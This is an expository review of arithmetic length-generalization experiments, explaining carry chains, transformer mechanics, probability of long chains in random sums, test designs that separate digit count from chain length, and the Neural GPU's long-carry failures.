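# Sequence length and carry-chain depth as rival explanations of failure in arithmetic extrapolation tests

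## How addition, carries and transformers work

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies current language models. Researchers like to test it on addition because they can generate any number of problems and know every answer. They often train a transformer on short numbers and then test it on longer ones. Success on the longer numbers is called length generalization, and it is often limited. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, trained one model on numbers of up to five digits, and its accuracy fell drastically at six digits. Longer numbers change two things at once, and either could explain the failure. They have digits in positions that were empty in training, so the model may have added the wrong digits together. They also let a carry travel through more columns than any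 carry in training, so the model may have found the right digits but got the carry wrong.

### Three kinds of column

Pencil-and-paper addition starts at the units column and moves left. In each column you add two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1, write down the last digit of the total, and carry 1 to the next column if the total is 10 or more. Ten choices for each digit and two for the carry make 200 possible cases. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) points out that all 200 occur in the sums of two-digit numbers. A model that has trained on every two-digit sum and still fails on three digits therefore does not lack a rule for any single column.

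For the carry alone, the sum of the two digits is all that matters. In a *generating* column the digits sum to 10 or more, and a carry goes out whatever comes in. In a *passing* column they sum to exactly 9, so a carry goes out only if one comes in. In an *absorbing* column they sum to 8 or less, and no carry ever goes out, because even with an incoming 1 the total stops at 9. In one line:

carry out = generating, or (passing and carry in)

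The carry into the units column is 0, and the carry out of each column is the carry into the next. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same recurrence for any base, with the base minus one in place of 9.

A *carry chain* is a generating column followed, towards the larger digits, by an unbroken run of passing columns. Its length is the number of columns in it, including the generating one. Only 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs sum to 9, so long chains are rare in random sums. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives the example 381 + 619 = 1000, which has a chain of length 3. The units, 1 + 9, generate a carry. The tens, 8 + 1, sum to 9 and pass it on, as do the hundreds, 3 + 6. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the units digits: if 619 is changed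 to 618, no column generates a carry, and the answer becomes 999, which differs from 1000 in every digit.

The sum 381 + 618 is a slightly awkward case for the terminology. It has no carry chain because it has no generating column, but settling its hundreds digit still requires checking as many columns to the right as before. All three columns are passing, so we can't tell that no carry is coming until we reach the units.

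999 + 999 = 1998 is the opposite case. The digits in every column sum to 18, so each column generates its own carry, and you can find the carry into any column by looking only at its right-hand neighbour. The three columns form a *carry run*, which is a series of consecutive columns that all send out a carry for any reason. This run contains three carry chains, each of length 1. When Sabbaghi and colleagues tested the two patterns separately, longer cascades through 9s lowered accuracy significantly, but longer carry runs did not.

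Papers define carry-chain length differently, so the lengths they report may not be comparable. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) counts only the columns that sum to 9, which makes 381 + 619 a chain of 2 and 381 + 618 a chain of 3. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts adjacent columns "in which a carry propagates", which might also include 999 + 999, where no column sums to 9.

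### What a transformer does with a sum

A transformer processes text as *tokens*, small pieces that software cuts the text into beforehand. In small addition experiments a token is usually a single digit or sign. Large language models often pack up to three digits into a token, which changes what counts as a column. Feng and colleagues cut numbers from the right, splitting 44505 + 9416 into 44, 505 and 9, 416, so that tokens line up by place value. The problem is then an addition in base 1000, where a passing column is one whose two tokens sum to 999. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5's tokenizer cuts from the left, so 44505 would become 445 and 05, and its tokens would not line up with those of a four-digit number.

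The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of *layers*, each with two parts. The first part, *attention*, moves information between positions. Each position computes a query, a key and a value. Its query is compared with the key of every position it can read, which in the usual language-model design means itself and the positions before it. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the corresponding value gets. The weights add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. If nearly all the weight lands on one position, this amounts to a lookup. The second part is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. For instance, attention could fetch an 8 and a 1 from the two numbers, and the feed-forward network could classify the pair as "passing".

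Attention by itself takes no account of token order, which arithmetic depends on. Most transformers therefore add a *position encoding*. An *absolute* encoding gives each position in the text its own vector. If the model learns these vectors and training never reaches position 40, the vector for position 40 is useless. A *relative* encoding instead supplies the distance between two positions, so a rule like "read the token three places back" can work anywhere in the text. Most current language models use a relative encoding called rotary encoding, or RoPE, which rotates queries and keys so that their match depends on how far apart they are.

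A task that depends only on position shows how much the choice of position encoding matters. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), small two-layer transformers learned to copy the token three places back in texts of up to 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, the transformer with RoPE was still perfect, while the one with learned absolute positions had dropped to an accuracy of 0.37.

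Longer numbers can also put matching digits at new distances from each other. In the text 12345+67890, the two digits of a column are six tokens apart, and with six-digit numbers they are seven apart. Sabbaghi and colleagues kept this distance constant by padding both numbers to a fixed length. Some encodings also represent all distances beyond a limit in the same way. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) includes one that clips distances at 16, so in a 20-digit sum without padding, the matching digit, 21 tokens away, would get the same vector as the digits beside it. An *unseen position* can therefore be either a digit place or a distance between matching digits that never occurred in training.

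Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested distance separately from text length. They kept every text at 256 tokens and had models copy ten tokens after a delay, which in training lay between 15 and 25. All the models did well inside that range. Outside it, the model with RoPE did worst and the one with no position encoding did best. A network that can look only at earlier tokens can infer some order from that restriction. They chose this design because a model given longer inputs also faces positions that are new to it, so its errors cannot simply be counted as a failure to generalize the task. The same reasoning applies directly to addition.

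The model produces the answer one token at a time, appending each token to the text and running the whole stack again for the next. In *forward order*, the way people print numbers, the largest place comes first. A model answering 381 + 619 must therefore write the leading 1 first, and that digit depends on the entire chain. The digits after it are easier. Since the leading digit is 1, the hundreds column must have sent out a carry. The hundreds digits sum to only 9, so a carry must also have come in, and the next digit is 0. The forward-order program that Zhou and colleagues wrote for addition uses this inference. So in forward order, it is mostly the digit just above the chain that requires looking far to the right.

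*Reversed order* writes the units digit first. This shortens the work because the next carry can be worked out from the answer digit just written and the two input digits in the same place. Reversal helps less with finding the digits to add. If only the answer is reversed, the distance from an answer digit to the digits it came from changes with every place, whereas in forward order it is the same for all places in a given problem.

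Most of these experiments report *exact match*, which counts an answer as right only if every digit is right. This score falls as answers get longer, even if the model's accuracy on each digit stays the same. A model that gets each digit right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, will score about 94 percent on six-digit answers and about 60 percent on 51-digit answers.

### Finding the digits and settling the carry

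For each digit of the answer, a model has to find the two digits in that column and work out the carry from the column to its right. Sabbaghi and colleagues describe both tasks as a list of positions to read. With numbers padded to 20 digits and positions counted from the right, the second answer digit depends on positions 2 and 23 for its own column and positions 1 and 22 for the carry.

A model that fails at the first job makes an *alignment error*, adding digits from different columns. Bie and colleagues give the example of 555555 + 123456, which equals 679011. A model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5679006. A model that fails at the second job makes a *carry error*, leaving out a carry or adding one too many, such as answering 39 for 10 + 19. These two types of error made up at least 55.6 percent of the mistakes of each of six large language models from 2024 and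 2025. Bie and colleagues counted only carry errors in which the column to the right totalled exactly 9 or 10.

The positions of matching digits depend only on the number of digits and the layout of the text, while carries depend on the digits' values. An experimenter can therefore vary one while holding the other fixed, though few ordinary tests do.

### Carrying one column at a time, or all at once

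"Depth" here can mean either the length of the carry chain or the number of layers in the network. The number of layers sets how many operations the network can perform one after another before it must produce a token. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) state in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. The network can get more sequential steps only by writing tokens and reading them back in.

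A transformer that carries the way people do seems likely to struggle with long carry chains. *ALTA* (2024) contains an addition program for a transformer that handles one column per step and needs N + 2 layers for N-digit numbers. An eight-layer network running that program could add numbers of at most six digits.

A network can avoid some of that work by summing all the columns at once and then moving the carries up one place per round, as in a procedure that Sabbaghi and colleagues sketch. For 381 + 619, the column sums are 9, 9, 10. They become 9, 10, 0 after one round, 10, 0, 0 after two, and the answer, 1, 0, 0, 0, after three. For 999 + 999, the sums are 18, 18, 18, and a single round gives 1, 9, 9, 8. The number of rounds equals the length of the longest carry chain, however many digits the numbers have. Still, a network with a fixed number of layers would run out of rounds on a long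 enough chain.

It does not have to work in rounds at all. A passing column contributes nothing of its own to the carry, so you can skip it. To find the carry into a column, go right to the nearest column that is not passing. If that column generates, the carry is 1. If it absorbs, or if there is no such column, the carry is 0. Feng and colleagues state an equivalent rule, comparing the position of the nearest generating column with that of the nearest absorbing one. Here it is at work on 478236 + 525719 = 1003955:

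| Column | Digits | Sum | Kind | Nearest column to the right that is not passing | Carry in | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 + 9 | 15 | generating | none | 0 | 5 |
| Tens | 3 + 1 | 4 | absorbing | units (generating) | 1 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 2 + 7 | 9 | passing | tens (absorbing) | 0 | 9 |
| Thousands | 8 + 5 | 13 | generating | tens (absorbing) | 0 | 3 |
| Ten-thousands | 7 + 2 | 9 | passing | thousands (generating) | 1 | 0 |
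| Hundred-thousands | 4 + 5 | 9 | passing | thousands (generating) | 1 | 0 |
| Millions | none | 0 | absorbing | thousands (generating) | 1 | 1 |

The longest chain has length 3, running from the thousands to the hundred-thousands. Moving carries up one place at a time would take three rounds, but each row of the table can be worked out without the result of any other row. For the millions digit, a single lookup skips two passing columns, and it could skip twenty. The steps are always to pair the digits, classify each column, find the nearest column that is not passing, and add.

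*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) labels each column 0, 1 or "uncertain". It combines two labels by keeping the higher column's label, or the lower column's if the higher one is uncertain. As a middle course, a network could use this rule to merge neighbouring groups in pairs, which would take three rounds for eight columns and four for sixteen. Electronic adders have used the same method for decades.

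So a fixed number of layers does not prevent a network from handling long carry chains. Feng and colleagues prove that a transformer with constant depth and width can add numbers of any length if the precision of its internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. If precision is also constant, constant depth is still enough, but the width in their construction grows with the square of the number of digits.

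Some tasks seem to have no such shortcut. He and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of permutations of five objects, a problem nobody knows how to solve with a fixed number of layers. Without written intermediate steps, the models were accurate only up to a certain input length, which grew with the number of layers. If a transformer has learned to add only by moving carries up one place per layer, it should likewise fail beyond a certain carry-chain length, and that length should increase with the number of layers. This pattern should not appear if the transformer has learned the lookup.

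The proofs use hand-chosen weights, though, and don't show that training would find them. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tests nearly the simplest version of the skill. Its sequences contain instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read, and the correct response to "read" is always the last bit written. Carrying has the same form, because a generating column writes a 1, an absorbing column writes a 0, and a passing column is ignored. A two-layer transformer can do the task in principle. The trained transformers, including a six-layer baseline with 19 million parameters, did very well on sequences like those in training but made sporadic errors on others. In training, 80 percent of the instructions were "ignore". Errors appeared when that share rose to 98 percent, which increases the distance back to the last write, and also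 when it fell to 10 percent, which puts many writes close together. The best remedies cut the errors tenfold but did not eliminate them. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads step by step and keeps a running memory, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

One cause suggested by Liu and colleagues complicates the division into two jobs. To find the last bit written, attention has to rank all the earlier writes by position. In a simplified one-layer model, they show that attention can put most of its weight on the wrong write unless the weights meet an exact condition. The carry shortcut needs the same ranking, because the network must pick the nearest column that is not passing. Positions not seen in training could plausibly disrupt this search even when the model has found the right two digits to add. The result would look like a carry error on a chain no longer than those in training.

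## Why digit count and chain length rise together, and how to vary them separately

Researchers usually test addition on random numbers, and longer numbers tend to produce longer carry chains. But going from 10 digits to 100 adds only about one column to the longest chain in a typical sum. Deriving this figure also shows which failures a random test can reveal, and how to build a test that varies digit count and chain length separately.

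### Carry chains in random sums

Suppose each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Of the 100 possible digit pairs in a column, 45 are generating, 10 are passing and 45 are absorbing, so their probabilities are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45.

A chain of length d or more needs a generating column with d − 1 passing columns directly to its left, which has probability 0.45 × 0.1^(d−1). It can't start in the last d − 1 columns, because it would run out of room, so n columns offer n − d + 1 starting places. The expected number of such chains in a sum is therefore

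(n − d + 1) × 0.45 × 0.1^(d−1)

| Digits (n) | Length 2 or more | Length 3 or more | Length 4 or more | Length 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.014 | 0.0009 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.036 | 0.0032 | 0.0003 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 0.22 | 0.021 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.044 | 0.0043 |

When the expected number of such chains is small, it nearly equals the probability that a sum contains at least one. When it is larger, some sums contain several, and the probability is roughly 1 − e^(−expected number). *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (Izsak and Pippenger, 2008) justifies this approximation for binary numbers. In 100-digit sums, the expected number of chains of length 3 or more is 0.44, so by this approximation about 36 percent of the sums contain at least one.

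For chains of length 2 or more, there is an exact method. Moj (2026), in *Cascade-free sequences, dispersion index, and state avoidance for stateful digit-wise operations*, counts the sums in which no passing column ever receives a carry. In decimal, the count a(n) for n columns follows

a(n) = 100 a(n−1) − 450 a(n−2), with a(0) = 1 and a(1) = 100

The first term counts the ways to append any of the 100 digit pairs to a shorter sum of this kind. The second subtracts the cases where the last two columns are a generating column followed by a passing one, which can be chosen in 45 × 10 = 450 ways. Dividing by the 100^n possible sums gives the share with no chain longer than 1. The share with a chain of at least 2 is therefore 17 percent at 5 digits, 35 percent at 10, 60 percent at 20 and 91 percent at 50.

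*How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures than the recurrence. It puts the share of sums with a chain longer than 1 at about 17 percent for 3 digits, 56 percent for 10 and 86 percent for 20, while the recurrence gives 9, 35 and 60 percent. The paper's figures are much closer to the share of sums with any passing column above the units (19, 61 and 86 percent), so they may include runs of passing columns that no carry enters.

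### How fast the longest chain grows

Computer designers studied this question long before anyone trained a neural network to add, because carrying takes time in an adding circuit. In *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann (1946) applied the same reasoning to binary numbers, where a column generates a carry with probability 1/4 and passes one along with probability 1/2. They showed that the longest chain in an n-digit addition averages at most log₂ n columns. For the 40-digit binary numbers of their planned machine, the average was 4.62.

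Donald Knuth found a more precise formula in 1978, and Pippenger (2001), in *Analysis of Carry Propagation in Addition*, derived the binary case by elementary methods. Grübel and Reimers (2001), in *On the Number of Iterations Required by von Neumann Addition*, give Knuth's result for any base b, with an average that grows as the base-b logarithm of the number of digits, n. They count the rounds of an adding procedure, which is one more than the length of the longest carry chain, so the longest chain in a random n-digit decimal sum averages about log₁₀ n + 0.4 columns, or 1.4 at 10 digits, 2.4 at 100 and 3.4 at 1,000.

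Carry runs grow much faster with digit count than chains do. A column that receives a carry sends one out unless it is absorbing, so a run continues with probability 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (Diaconis and Fulman, 2008) gives a general formula for successive carries that yields the same value. Each additional column makes a chain ten times rarer but a run only about 1.8 times rarer. Ten times the digits therefore adds log 10 / log(1/0.55), or about 3.9 columns, to the longest run, which averages about 3 columns at 10 digits and between 6 and 7 at 100. Anyone who mistakes runs for chains will conclude that long numbers are much harder than they are.

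Chains are even rarer for large language models that put three digits in each token. If the tokens line up by place value, only 1,000 of a column's million possible pairs are passing, so the chance of passing falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. A random 30-digit sum has on average 1.3 chains of length 2 or more when each token is one digit, but only 0.0045 when each token is three digits, so random sums barely test carry chains in such a model.

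### Three reasons for a lower score

A model that does well on random 5-digit sums and badly on random 50-digit sums could be failing because the longer sums use digit positions it never saw in training. This problem affects every sum of the new length, whatever its digits, and it can begin as soon as the numbers are one digit longer than those in training.

The model could also be failing because of carry chains, which become more frequent and longer as the number of digits grows. A model that mishandled one in ten chains of length 2 or more, and made no other mistakes, would get about 4 percent of random 10-digit sums wrong and about 20 percent of random 50-digit sums, even if its training data included every one of those chain lengths.

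Alternatively, the model may fail more often on longer problems simply because it has more chances to make a mistake. Even with 99.9 percent accuracy on each column, exact match falls from 99.5 percent at 5 columns to about 90 percent at 100.

The size of an accuracy drop and the length at which it occurs can narrow down the cause. Sabbaghi and colleagues' model had trained on numbers of up to five digits and failed drastically at six. Only about 4.5 in a million random six-digit sums contain a chain of length 6, and even a model that failed on every chain of length 2 or more would get 79 percent of six-digit sums right. If the error rate per column stayed constant, one extra column couldn't lower accuracy much either, so the new position is by far the most likely cause.

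A high score on long random sums is weak evidence that a model can handle long carry chains. By the same arithmetic, a test of 1,000 random 100-digit sums should contain only about four chains of length 5 or more. A model could get every sum containing one wrong and still score about 99.6 percent.

### Building sums with a chosen chain length

Since random sampling almost never produces long chains, the experimenter has to build them. This procedure makes two n-digit numbers whose longest chain is exactly d, for any d smaller than n:

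1. Choose the column where the chain starts, leaving at least one free column above the place where it will end.
2. Give that column one of the 45 generating pairs.
3. Give each of the next d − 1 columns to the left one of the 10 passing pairs.
4. Give the column after those an absorbing pair, which ends the chain.
5. Fill every other column with one of the 90 pairs that do not sum to 9.
6. Make sure the leftmost column has an absorbing pair with no zeros, such as 3 and 4. Both numbers and the answer will then have exactly n digits.

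Leaving passing columns out of the filler in step 5 keeps every other chain at length 1, so a second long chain can't cause an error that the experimenter blames on the first. It also prevents runs of columns that sum to 9 but receive no carry, as in 381 + 618, which require just as long a search.

With n = 10 and d = 4, the procedure might produce 3591284736 + 4063715528 = 7655000264. The chain starts in the hundreds, where 7 + 5 generates a carry, and three passing columns pass it up to the millions. Changing the second number's digits in those three columns so that each generates its own carry gives 3591284736 + 4063937528 = 7655222264. Both sums have six carries, in the same columns, and a carry run of four, but the longest chain has dropped from 4 to 1. If a model gets the second sum right and the first wrong, neither the number of carries nor the length of the run can be the reason.

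The filler should follow the same rules at every chain length. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found that some purpose-built long-chain problems were easier than more varied problems with shorter chains. Obvious digit patterns could have that effect.

Experimenters can use the same approach for training data. In balanced carry sampling, Zhou and colleagues pick the chain length first and then a random problem that contains a chain of that length.

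### A pair that differs in one input digit

An even tighter comparison changes a single digit:

163247 + 521755 = 685002

163247 + 521751 = 684998

In both sums, the tens and hundreds are passing columns, since 4 + 5 and 2 + 7 each make 9, and the thousands column is absorbing. The sums differ only in one units digit. In the first, 7 + 5 generates a carry, which travels through both passing columns and raises the thousands digit of the answer from 4 to 5. In the second, 7 + 1 generates no carry. Changing that one input digit changes four digits of the answer.

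The two sums have the same number of digits in the same places, and so do their answers. This is an advantage over the pair 381 + 619 and 381 + 618, whose answers have four digits and three. If a model can't find matching digits in six-digit numbers, it should usually fail on both sums. If it can find them but loses the carry, it should fail on only the first.

The wrong answer can show how far the carry got. Suppose a model computes each answer digit separately and adds a carry only if it detects one. If it uses no columns to the right of the digit it is computing, it will answer 684992. If it uses one column to the right, it gets the tens digit right and answers 684902. With two columns it answers 684002, and with three it answers correctly. Errors may be harder to interpret when a model writes in forward order. Once it has written 4 for the thousands, the hundreds and tens digits consistent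 with that mistake are both 9, so it may answer 684992 even if it could have detected the carry into the tens.

A model might also treat every row of 9s as passing on a carry. It would then get the first sum right and answer 685008 to the second. A test containing only sums with real carries couldn't distinguish this shortcut from correct carrying. A good test therefore includes both sums in each pair and gives credit only when the model gets both right. Wang and colleagues used pairs of this type to study how language models handle carries.

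### Predictions for each combination

Varying digit count and chain length separately gives four combinations to test. In this table, "positions" means the explanation that the model fails because of unseen positions, and "carries" means the explanation that it fails on chains longer than it learned to handle.

| | Chain length seen in training | Chain longer than any in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Digit count seen in training** | Both predict success | Positions: success. Carries: failure |
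| **More digits than in training** | Positions: failure. Carries: success | Both predict failure |

The useful cells are the two where the explanations predict different results. A test that uses both longer numbers and longer carry chains falls in the bottom-right cell, where failure fits both explanations.

The top-right cell is often empty because a chain can't have more columns than the numbers have digits. If training covers every chain length that fits, a test at a familiar digit count can't include a longer one. Adding more long chains to the training set doesn't change this. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) did so with 20-digit numbers, and its training chains still could not exceed 20 columns.

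An experimenter can vary the two separately by capping chain length in training below the digit count. For instance, they could train a model on numbers of up to 10 digits and discard every sum with a chain of length 4 or more, which removes only about 1 in 300 random 10-digit sums. Then 10-digit sums with chains of 4 to 9 fill the top-right cell, and 20-digit sums with chains of at most 3 fill the bottom-left one.

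A failure in the top-right cell would show that the model had learned a limited method from this data, but not that the same network is incapable of learning a better one. A rule that looks at most three columns to the right gives the correct answer to every sum in the capped training set, so nothing in the data would push the model towards a more general rule.

Without a cap, a chain length can count as "seen in training" after very few examples. A set of 100,000 random 5-digit sums contains only four or five chains of length 5. Whether a model can learn from so few examples is a separate question from whether it can extrapolate. The experimenter should count the training examples for each chain length and decide in advance how many are enough to call that length seen.

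If failures came from having more chances to make a mistake, exact match would fall gradually from the top row to the bottom row, while accuracy on a single column stayed the same. Chain length would make little difference.

Both explanations can also be partly right. A model might find the two digits of a column at a new position but fail to find the nearest column that isn't passing, as Liu and colleagues' work on attention suggests. It would then handle chains of length 3 in 10-digit sums but fail on them in 20-digit sums, even though it had seen many such chains in training. It would still handle chains of length 1 in both. Averaging accuracy over all the familiar chain lengths would hide this difference, so it is better to report accuracy for each chain length at each digit count.

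### Ways the confound can return

The number of carries in a sum is a poor substitute for the length of its longest carry chain. Diaconis and Fulman, drawing on earlier work by John Holte, explain that in the long run half of all columns produce a carry, whatever the base. By their formula, a random 10-digit sum has 4.9 carries on average and a 100-digit sum has 49.9. The longest chain grows by only one column between those lengths. Because the number of carries rises almost in step with digit count, a graph of accuracy against it mostly shows the effect of length.

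Chain position also matters, because longer chains have fewer places to start. In a 10-digit sum with the top column reserved, a chain of length 2 can start in any of eight columns, but a chain of length 9 can start only in the units. The length-9 chain would therefore always change the leading digit, while shorter ones usually would not. Ending every chain in the same column avoids this problem. In 20-digit sums, for example, each chain could end in the twelfth column from the right. The carry would always arrive in the thirteenth column, and only the distance back to the generating column would vary.

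That distance is the chain length, so it can't be held constant as chains grow. A model that fails on longer chains may therefore have too few layers or be unable to attend that far, and the experimenter has to vary the number of layers to tell which.

Leading zeros can alter both the digit count and the carries. A number with exactly n digits cannot start with 0, which leaves 81 possible pairs for the top column. Of these, 45 are generating, 8 are passing and 28 are absorbing, so a random sum is more likely to gain an extra digit than it would be under the basic probabilities. If one number is shorter than the other, its missing digits act as zeros. Those columns can't generate a carry, and they pass one on only where the longer number has a 9.

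Padding short numbers with leading zeros tests new positions without adding carries, but the zeros can cause failures of their own. Price and colleagues' network multiplied 2 by 2 correctly but failed on the same problem when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. A model that has never seen leading zeros might fail on a padded sum for that reason alone.

Finally, because exact match falls with length, comparisons between chain lengths should use sums with the same number of digits. Accuracy per digit has a different bias. If a model answers 684992 instead of 685002, it has missed one carry but written three wrong digits. On a chain of length 10, the same mistake would produce ten wrong digits. Scoring only the digit just above the chain avoids both problems. In the matched pair, this is the thousands digit, which should be 5 in one answer and 4 in the other.

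## The Neural GPU: right on random long numbers, wrong on long carries

The earliest clear case of this confound predates the transformer. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained a network on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, and it added 2,000-bit numbers without error. A year later, Price and colleagues, including Sutskever, found that networks of the same design made errors on far shorter numbers when a carry had to pass through many digits.

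### A network that takes more steps on longer numbers

The Neural GPU is a recurrent convolutional network without attention. It places the whole problem on a grid of cells, one symbol to a row, and updates every cell repeatedly. In each update, a cell computes its new value from its own value and those of nearby cells, using the same weights as every other cell. After the last update, the network reads the answer off the same grid. Kaiser and Sutskever compare this to a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow one local rule.

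The cells share their weights, so no digit place has its own weights that could go untrained, as can happen with learned absolute positions. But matching digits are still further apart in longer numbers. The two bits of a column are 21 cells apart when adding 20-bit numbers and 31 apart when adding 30-bit numbers.

The Neural GPU runs more updates on longer inputs. Two 30-bit numbers and a plus sign make 61 symbols, so the network runs its two layers 61 times. Even if information moves only one cell per layer, it can cross 122 cells, which is enough to bring matching bits together and then carry through 30 columns. A Neural GPU should therefore have enough steps for a long carry chain, whereas a transformer might fail on one because it has too few layers.

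### Perfect scores up to 2,000 bits

Kaiser and Sutskever trained on 10,000 random sums of each length up to 20 bits, about 200,000 in all, with the units digit first in both the problem and the answer. They compared the Neural GPU with an LSTM that had attention and with an earlier recurrent network that used a stack as memory. These are the exact-match scores for addition:

| Bits per number | Neural GPU | Network with a stack | LSTM with attention |
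|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Neural GPU also scored 100 percent on multiplication at every length tested, up to 2,000 bits. These were the best results from 729 training runs with different settings and random seeds, which fix a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Usually only a few of the 729 networks still worked at 2,000 bits.

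The test numbers were a hundred times longer than the training numbers, but their carry chains were hardly longer. The longest chain in a random 2,000-bit sum averages about 10 columns. The 20-bit numbers used in training have room for a chain twice that long. About 50 of every 10,000 random 20-bit sums should contain a chain of 10 or more, so the network had been trained on chains of that length.

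A carry run in binary addition continues until it reaches an absorbing column, and each random column has a 1/4 chance of being absorbing. About half of all random 2,000-bit sums contain a run of more than 20 columns, so a network that failed on runs that long could not have scored 100 percent.

### Failures past 20 steps of carry

Price and colleagues also trained on numbers of up to 20 digits. Their networks got more than 99 percent of random 100-digit sums exactly right. But the networks typically failed on sums built to make a carry travel more than about 20 steps.

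Random tests are unlikely to detect this failure on long carries. Price and colleagues point out that in random binary numbers, the probability of carrying a bit k times is 2^−k, which for 20 steps is about one in a million. Each column passes a carry along with probability one half, so their steps correspond to carry chains, not runs. A network that got every chain longer than 20 wrong and made no other mistakes would fail on about one in 52,000 random 100-bit sums and one in 2,100 random 2,000-bit sums. Kaiser and Sutskever's best network may well have had the same flaw, and their tests would probably have missed it.

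So the confound also works in reverse: a high score on long random numbers can hide an inability to carry far.

Price and colleagues then mixed sums with long carries into the 20-digit training data. The networks learned to carry 20 steps correctly but still failed at 30, which was longer than any carry in training. The earlier failures at around 20 steps were therefore not a limit of the architecture. They occurred because random sums almost never contain carries that long.

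The networks failed much sooner in decimal addition. Price and colleagues trained 1,121 of them with different random seeds. Of these, 94 percent failed at carries of 7 to 9 digits, and the best handled carries of up to 112. Kaiser and Price's *neural-gpu* code repository gives the command for these runs, which used 128 filters per layer (the 2015 networks had 24) and up to 100,000 training steps. A Neural GPU can evidently learn to carry across more than five times as many digits as its training numbers had, but it rarely does.

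The training numbers had up to 20 digits in both binary and decimal, so if digit count alone set the limit, it should be about the same in either base. But long carry chains are much rarer in decimal. In a training set the size of Kaiser and Sutskever's, you would expect about one chain of length 16 or more in binary. In decimal, you would expect about five of length 6 or more, with only about a 38 percent chance that any reached 7. Ten times as much data would lengthen the longest expected chains by only about two columns in binary and one in decimal. In both bases, the typical network seems to have failed on chains slightly longer than the longest its training set was likely to contain.

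### Multiplying 2 by 2 with 99 zeros in front

Price and colleagues found other failures in decimal multiplication. A network that got less than 1 percent of random 100-digit problems wrong also failed on very symmetric numbers and on problems with long carries. It failed much more often when multiplying single digits with 99 zeros in front. One trained network got 38 of the 100 possible pairs of digits wrong.

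In the paper's examples, the network got 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 right with the zeros added, but got 2 × 1, 2 × 2, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4 wrong. The wrong answers ended in 7, 14, 21 and 28, seven times the second number, and had a block of stray digits further up. Neither sequence length nor carry-chain depth explains these errors, because the network could handle 100-digit numbers and 2 × 2 involves no carry. Like long carry chains, these problems almost never appear in random samples.

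Networks trained with different seeds failed on different zero-padded problems, so Price and colleagues conclude that averaging several networks would remove those errors. But all the networks failed on long carries, and averaging can't correct a mistake that every network makes. Kaiser and Sutskever had found that averaging the outputs of five networks almost always gave perfect generalization on their binary tasks, but those networks could easily still have failed on long carries.

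### What the failure at 30 steps leaves open

The addition results cover three of the four combinations of digit count and chain length, once the training data include long carries:

| | Chain length seen in training | Chain longer than any in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 20 digits** | Carries of 20 steps: success | Impossible, since the chain would not fit |
| **More than 20 digits** | Random 100-digit sums: over 99 percent right | Carries of 30 steps: failure |

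The networks' success on random 100-digit sums (the bottom-left cell) rules out the simplest form of the positions explanation, that new digit places alone are enough to make them fail.

But chain length alone may not have caused the failure at 30. A carry of 30 steps needs numbers of about 30 digits, and training stopped at 20, so the digit count was also new. The networks may have learned a rule that only works across about 20 columns, or they may carry less reliably in longer numbers, where even a chain of 15 or 20 would fail. The score on random 100-digit sums doesn't show which explanation is right. In binary, the longest chain in such a sum averages about 6 columns, and only about one sum in 760 has a chain of 15 or more. A network could get all of those wrong and still score above 99.8 percent.

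A direct test would compare carry chains of 20 and 30 in numbers of the same length, say 40 digits. If the networks got the chains of 20 right and the chains of 30 wrong, chain length would be the cause. If they failed on both, the extra digits would be at least part of the cause.

The decimal failures are better evidence that long carries cause the errors, because a chain of 7 to 9 columns fits in a 20-digit number. In a test on 20-digit numbers, only the chain would be new, or at least very rare in training.

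These networks also had some difficulty finding the right digits. More training runs succeeded at binary addition when Price and colleagues wrote the two numbers one above the other, so that matching digits shared a column, than when they wrote them side by side. Addition was hardest to learn when the numbers were side by side without padding. Aligning the numbers made multiplication harder to learn, however.

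### Random tests after 2016

Later work on similar networks often used only random tests. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (Freivalds and Liepins, 2017) introduced a version that trained faster and generalized more reliably on binary multiplication. At 2,000 bits per number, two of the five networks got more than 99 percent of the answer's bits right. The networks were less reliable at getting whole answers right. Most made a few errors even on short problems, sometimes ones from the training set, and Freivalds and Liepins did not know why.

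The change that helped most was replacing the network's smooth activation functions with ones that clip values sharply at a maximum and a minimum. This hints at one way a long carry could fail. If a network passes a carry along as a number that weakens slightly in each column, the carry may still be readable after 20 columns but too weak after 30. Nobody in these studies tested that directly.

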